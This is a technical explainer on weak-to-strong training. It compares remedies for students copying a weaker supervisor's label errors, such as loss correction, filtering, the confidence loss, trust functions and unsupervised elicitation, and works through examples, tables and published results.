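Suppose an engineer wants to know whether each photograph shows water or land, and uses the label "duck" for water and "sparrow" for land. Labeller B, which uses only the background, would give this engineer 10,000 correct labels. A second engineer, who wants to know the species, would get the same labels, but 1,000 of them would be wrong. A training method that is given only the photographs and labels has to treat both cases the same way, so it can't correct the second engineer's labels without adding errors to the first engineer's.

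Every remedy that doesn't use correct labels therefore depends on an assumption, such as that the errors are random or that the rule a pretrained student learns most easily is the one its trainers want.

### The same labels, two different truths

Li and Cai built a small example in which this ambiguity reverses two practical decisions: whether to train a student on a supervisor's labels at all, and how much weight to give each of two supervisors. Each input consists of three independent coin tosses, u, z and v, which are either +1 or −1. The student is a linear model that can use u and z but not v. The two supervisors' outputs are

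g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v.

The correct function is either f₊ = ½u + v or its opposite, f₋ = −½u − v. Nothing in the inputs or the supervisors' outputs shows which.

A student trained on g₁ learns 2u + z. Because the tosses are independent, the average squared difference between two of these functions is the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. If f₊ is correct, supervisor 1 has an error of 1.5² + 1² = 3.25, and its student, which lacks the v term, has an error of 4.25. If f₋ is correct, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25.

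| | If f₊ is correct | If f₋ is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Training on supervisor 1's labels therefore gives worse results in one case and better results in the other. The last row is for a student trained on a weighted average of both supervisors' outputs. If supervisor 1 has weight w, the student learns (4w − 2)u + z. The best w gives u its correct coefficient, which is ½ or −½ depending on the case, and the error is then 2. Using the w that suits the other case gives an error of 3. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both cases, and no method without correct labels can guarantee a smaller error, however many unlabelled examples it has or students it trains.

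If these two functions are the only candidates, a single correct label is enough to tell which is right. When u and v are both 1, for instance, f₊ is 1.5 and f₋ is −1.5. In general, more labels are necessary, but how many depends on the number of supervisors, not the size of the student. Li and Cai prove that if someone uses n random correct labels to choose the weights for m supervisors, the student's average excess error is at most V(m − 1)/n, where V is an upper limit on the average squared label. With five supervisors, V = 1 and 200 labels, this bound is 0.02. The number of labels needed to detect whether training helps at all grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels.

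These guarantees concern average error, and a random sample of labelled examples can miss a small group. If the group makes up a share p of the data, the chance that n random examples include none of its members is (1 − p)ⁿ. The same factor appears in Li and Cai's formula for rare cases. Among 100 random images from the Waterbirds training set, there is a 31% chance that none shows a waterbird on land. If minority examples can be found, it is therefore better to spend part of a small labelling budget on them.

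Correct labels can also help a student use what it has already learned. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a new last layer on correct labels and kept the rest of the model fixed. Accuracy averaged 72% with the original pretrained model and 78% with a model first fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the student's features, even though some of those labels were wrong. Burns and colleagues did not report how few correct labels the last layer needed, and these tasks had no known minority group.

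### Correcting the loss with known error rates

The corrected loss from the earlier section on group-dependent errors combines the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite label, so that random flips cancel on average. Wang and colleagues use a different correction for each group. To see why this matters, suppose the trainers know only the overall flip rate r. In a group with a true flip rate of e, the corrected loss gives the correct label an average weight of

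(1 − e − r)/(1 − 2r)

and the wrong label an average weight of (e − r)/(1 − 2r). The correct label has the larger weight only if e is below one half, exactly as without any correction. If a labeller is wrong at random on 60% of the minority and never on the majority, r is 6%, and in the minority the correct label gets a weight of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.61. The student still learns the wrong answer there.

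If the trainers use the group's own error rate, the weights become 1 and 0. The algebra also works for error rates above one half, although Wang and colleagues' theory excludes them. Labeller B's error rate on the minority is 100%, so the correction reverses every minority label, which makes the whole set correct. The correction fails only when the error rate is exactly one half, because the labels then carry no information about the truth.

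The rates are hard to know. Someone has to identify the minority photographs and check some of their labels. With 50 checked photographs, an estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so it does not reliably show whether the true rate is above one half. If the true rate is 55% but the estimate is 45%, the correct label gets a weight of 0 and the wrong one gets a weight of 1.

Wang and colleagues designed a second method that relies less on knowing the error rates. In their experiments with group-dependent errors, both methods improved accuracy and fairness.

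Group error rates are still too coarse when errors depend on something else within the group. For example, the labeller that is wrong on 20% of the minority photographs is wrong on exactly those with small birds. A correction for a 20% flip rate gives the wrong label for a small bird a weight of 4/3 and the correct label a weight of −1/3, so it strengthens the error. The true error rate for a group is therefore useful only if the errors within the group are close to random. In the checker experiment with wrong reference answers, a correction that used the true error rates also failed.

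### Ignoring labels that look wrong

Other methods use the student's own predictions to guess which labels are wrong. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives to the label. The penalty is very large when the student considers the label very unlikely. Generalized cross-entropy replaces it with

(1 − p^q)/q,

where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger q, the penalty never exceeds 1/q, and each label influences the student p^q times as strongly as under ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 90% keeps 93% of its influence, while a label at 1% keeps only 4%.

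This loss is sensible if the labels to which the student gives low probability are mostly wrong, as they are when errors are random and the student has learned to recognise the birds. If the student has learned to recognise the background instead, it also gives low probability to correct labels for the minority group. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which this loss amplified the bias of models trained on correct labels with a spurious feature. Burns and colleagues found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy in preliminary tests on their own tasks.

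A filter goes further and removes suspicious examples. With Labeller A, which flips a random 10% of its labels, this can go wrong if a partly trained student relies on the background and the filter drops every label that disagrees with the student's prediction.

| A's labels | Number | Does the label match the background? | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct | 8,100 | yes | kept |
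| Majority, wrong | 900 | no | dropped |
| Minority, correct | 900 | no | dropped |
| Minority, wrong | 100 | yes | kept |

The filter raises the accuracy of the labels from 90% to 98.8%, but it removes every correct minority label. The background rule now fits all 8,200 remaining photographs, so the remaining errors, which were harmless in A, are now harmful, as in B. If the student already relied on the bird, the same filter would keep exactly the 9,000 correct labels.

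A filter can instead select examples by the supervisor's confidence. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The supervisors' confidence was generally a good guide to their accuracy, so poor calibration doesn't explain why the filter stopped helping. One possible reason is that it discards most of the data, including examples on which the student could have averaged out errors.

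### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

The confidence loss keeps all the examples but adds the student's own answers to the training target. For each example, it is

(1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's current answer),

where CE is cross-entropy and the student's current answer is rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. The student therefore learns the task from the weak labels first, and its own answers gain influence later.

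Suppose the supervisor gives one answer a probability of c, and the student currently favours the other. The combined target for the student's answer is then

α + (1 − α)(1 − c).

With α = 0.75 and c = 0.9, the target is 0.775. If α is at least one half, the target never falls below one half, so it can't favor the weak label over the student's prediction on that example. Training on the labels of other examples can still change that prediction.

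The confidence loss helps if the student's early disagreements with the supervisor are mostly correct. On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the two models was large, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop training added about 0.15 to the PGR of plain training, but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss. This suggests that students trained with the confidence loss copied fewer errors late in training.

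The loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and on some datasets it made little difference or did harm. It also implicitly assumes two classes of equal size, because it adjusts the cut-off for rounding the student's answers so that half of each batch counts as positive. Burns and colleagues had rebalanced their datasets to make the classes equal.

When the prompt included the weak label, the average PGR with this loss was indistinguishable from zero (0.046 ± 0.108). The student had presumably learned to repeat the label by the time α had grown, so the loss could only reinforce that behavior.

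Liu and colleagues compared the confidence loss with their own method, described below, on Waterbirds, a dataset with a spurious feature. They reported the difference between the two methods' gains. Subtracting it from their method's gain implies that the confidence loss raised worst-group accuracy over plain training by about 6% with a balanced supervisor and 29% with a biased one. These are relative gains, so an increase from 50% to 53% counts as 6%. The results are encouraging, but they come from one dataset, with α chosen by a search over four values.

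Several simpler attempts to discourage copying failed. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight penalties, randomly switching off parts of the network, or restricting fine-tuning to small changes in each layer. They also tried the remedy suggested by the theory of neighbours, penalising a student for answering a rephrased question differently, but saw no improvement on the few language datasets they tested. They did not tune any of these methods extensively, so better versions may exist.

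### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues' method combines a filter with generalized cross-entropy. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they select a fraction of the examples, those on which the student is most confident, and retrain the student on the supervisor's labels for them. The method doesn't require group labels.

The researchers tested the remedy with a biased supervisor and balanced student data, and with a balanced supervisor and student data that had the original small share of minority examples. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons across all the pairs of models and datasets. All three exceptions had a biased supervisor and included the image model MAE. The table shows the mean relative gain in worst-group accuracy. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower worst-group accuracy was when the researchers retrained on all the examples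 or used ordinary cross-entropy.

| Supervisor and dataset | Relative gain | Without selection | With ordinary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, Waterbirds | 32.2% | −8.6 | −2.4 |
| Biased, BFFHQ | 3.6% | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Biased, BG-COCO | 3.7% | −5.4 | −1.5 |
| Balanced, Waterbirds | 10.1% | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Balanced, BFFHQ | 4.1% | −2.8 | −4.3 |
| Balanced, BG-COCO | 11.8% | −6.3 | −3.8 |

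With a biased supervisor, selecting which examples to retrain on matters more than the choice of loss. On BFFHQ and BG-COCO, the figures suggest that retraining on all the examples would have been worse than not retraining.

When the supervisor is biased and the data are balanced, the examples on which the student is most confident come almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of their labels are correct. Surprisingly, the method therefore improves accuracy on the minority group by removing minority examples, which is what made the filter on A's labels harmful.

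The weighted vote from the section on majority labels helps to explain the difference. There, s is the weight of photographs that share only the species with a new photograph, and b is the weight of those that share only the background. If the data are balanced and the labeller is wrong at random on a share e of the minority, the vote on a duck on land is correct when

s − b > 2e − 1.

If the labeller mislabels every minority photograph, s would have to exceed b by more than 1, which is impossible because both weights lie between 0 and 1. Without the minority photographs, the condition is s > b. Removing them therefore helps when more than half of their labels are wrong and the student's features favour the species. When fewer than half are wrong, as with labeller A, removing them discards useful evidence.

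The method doesn't use group labels, but it does require other information. Liu and colleagues searched over the share of examples to keep and over three values of q. When the supervisor was biased, they tried only shares of 60% or less to favour the majority group, a choice that relied on knowing about the bias. They also set aside a fifth of the balanced test data for validation where needed. Someone without correctly labelled, balanced validation data would have to choose these settings another way, and might gain less.

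### Learning which labels to trust

A supervisor's internal activations may show that an answer is unreliable even when its stated confidence does not. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran the supervisor on a dataset with correct labels, marked each of its answers as right or wrong, and trained a small network to predict these marks from the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of each answer. They then used the network to score the weak labels for a new dataset and trained the student only on the labels with the highest scores.

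The correct labels can come from a different dataset, but the format should be the same. For multiple-choice questions, the labelled data came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the students trained on five other question sets. For competition mathematics, the labelled problems were easier than the new ones. For chess, both sets came from the same collection of puzzles. The scores became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

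The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent for some of the pairs. Except for the untrained student, all the students in the same row trained on the same number of examples.

| Task, supervisor and student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Supervisor's most confident labels | Most trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
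| Questions, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On the knowledge questions, students trained on trusted labels were about as accurate as those trained on correct ones. For Qwen3, though, random weak labels already gave most of the improvement, and on chess the larger OLMo2 student remained 13 points behind.

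In the last row, weak labels beat ordinary correct ones mostly because of which puzzles were chosen. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles with trusted labels but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's correct moves, the student scored 43.6%. The trusted labels came mostly from easier puzzles, but a random selection with the same mix of difficulties gave only 35.9%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the advantage.

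These experiments did not measure accuracy on a minority group, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave open whether their filter suppresses particular groups or viewpoints. With labeller B, a perfect trust function would keep the majority and drop the entire minority. The remaining labels would all be correct, but they would fit both the species rule and the background rule. Such a function is possible only if the supervisor's activations contain some information about the bird. If they contain only the background, a duck on land looks the same as a sparrow on land, and no function of the activations can separate the wrong label from the correct one.

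Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe how to choose a cut-off score with a small sample of correct labels from the new task. Among n sampled examples above the cut-off, let w be the share of wrong weak labels. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true share is at most

w + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

To keep this limit at 10% with 95% confidence, the sample needs about 150 examples above the cut-off, even if all their labels are correct. The limit also applies only to the average error rate, so a filtered set could satisfy it while every label was wrong for a group making up 5% of the set.

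### Doing without weak labels

One way to avoid copying a supervisor's errors is not to use its labels. Unsupervised elicitation tries to extract knowledge already encoded in a pretrained model. One method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation get confident and opposite scores. Another prompts the model with its own earlier answers as examples. A related approach trains on correct labels for an easy task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger, and applies the result to a harder one.

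These methods can't inherit errors from weak labels on the target task, but they must assume that the feature they find will be truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another feature is more prominent than truth in the model's activations. They used Llama 3.1 8B to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each school mathematics problem, and added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions at random.

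When the prompt stated that a character agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. Adding the character's opinion resembles the test in which Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into the prompt, but here the opinion affected the answers even though no training label rewarded the model for agreeing.

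Features can also interfere with each other in natural text. Canavan and colleagues asked for the factual accuracy of political statements that also had a known political leaning. Nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the leaning better than the facts. When the prompt asked for the leaning instead, the same methods gave answers that matched it, as intended. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in online comments, most methods still detected toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

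The researchers tried to reduce the problem in two ways: combining up to 256 directions in the activations, in the hope that some would track the truth, and using the easy labelled task to steer the search. Combinations of directions found by principal component analysis, which picks out the main ways the activations vary, were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning. But no method did well across all the tests. The results may also somewhat overstate how well the purely unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of a direction meant "true".

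Rare cases were also a problem. In one test, the methods had to rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones. When 99% or more of the unlabelled training examples were safe, no method that used those examples ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one more than 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The probe trained only on the easy task did so 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 67% with the smaller model.

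Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods, but their results bear on the confidence loss, because it also reinforces whatever answer the student predicts. Weak labels can at least indicate which task the trainers intend. In elicitation, that information has to come from the prompt or an easier task.

### How the remedies compare

In the table, "fully imitable" means that the student can reproduce every error, for instance because the weak label is in the prompt. Most published tests used a supervisor's ordinary mistakes, which fall somewhere between the three columns, so those tests don't count here as tests of any column. The reweighting row refers to Jo and colleagues' method from the earlier sections. Percentage gains are relative to plain weak-to-strong training.

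| Remedy | What it needs to know or assume | Random errors | Group-dependent errors | Fully imitable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss corrected by error rates | Each group's error rate and members | Cancels them on average | Better accuracy and fairness for Wang and colleagues | Untested |
| Generalized cross-entropy alone | Surprising labels are mostly wrong | Intended use, but untested in weak-to-strong training | Untested | Untested |
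| Supervisor's most confident labels | Confidence reflects accuracy in every group | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Confidence loss | The student's early answers are mostly right; classes are balanced | Little need, since plain training does well | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds up about 6% and 29% | Average PGR of 0.046 |
| Retraining on confident examples | Suitable settings, probably from validation data | Untested | Worst-group accuracy up 4% to 32% | Untested |
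| Trust functions | Correct labels for a similar task | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reweighting with a validation set | Correct labels and groups for a small sample | Worst-group accuracy of 85.3% with 30% of labels flipped | 78.3% with 60% of minority labels flipped | Untested |
| Elicitation without weak labels | The wanted feature is the most salient | No weak labels to copy | No weak labels to copy, but often follows a salient feature instead | No weak labels to copy, but an opinion in the prompt cost most methods over 10 points |
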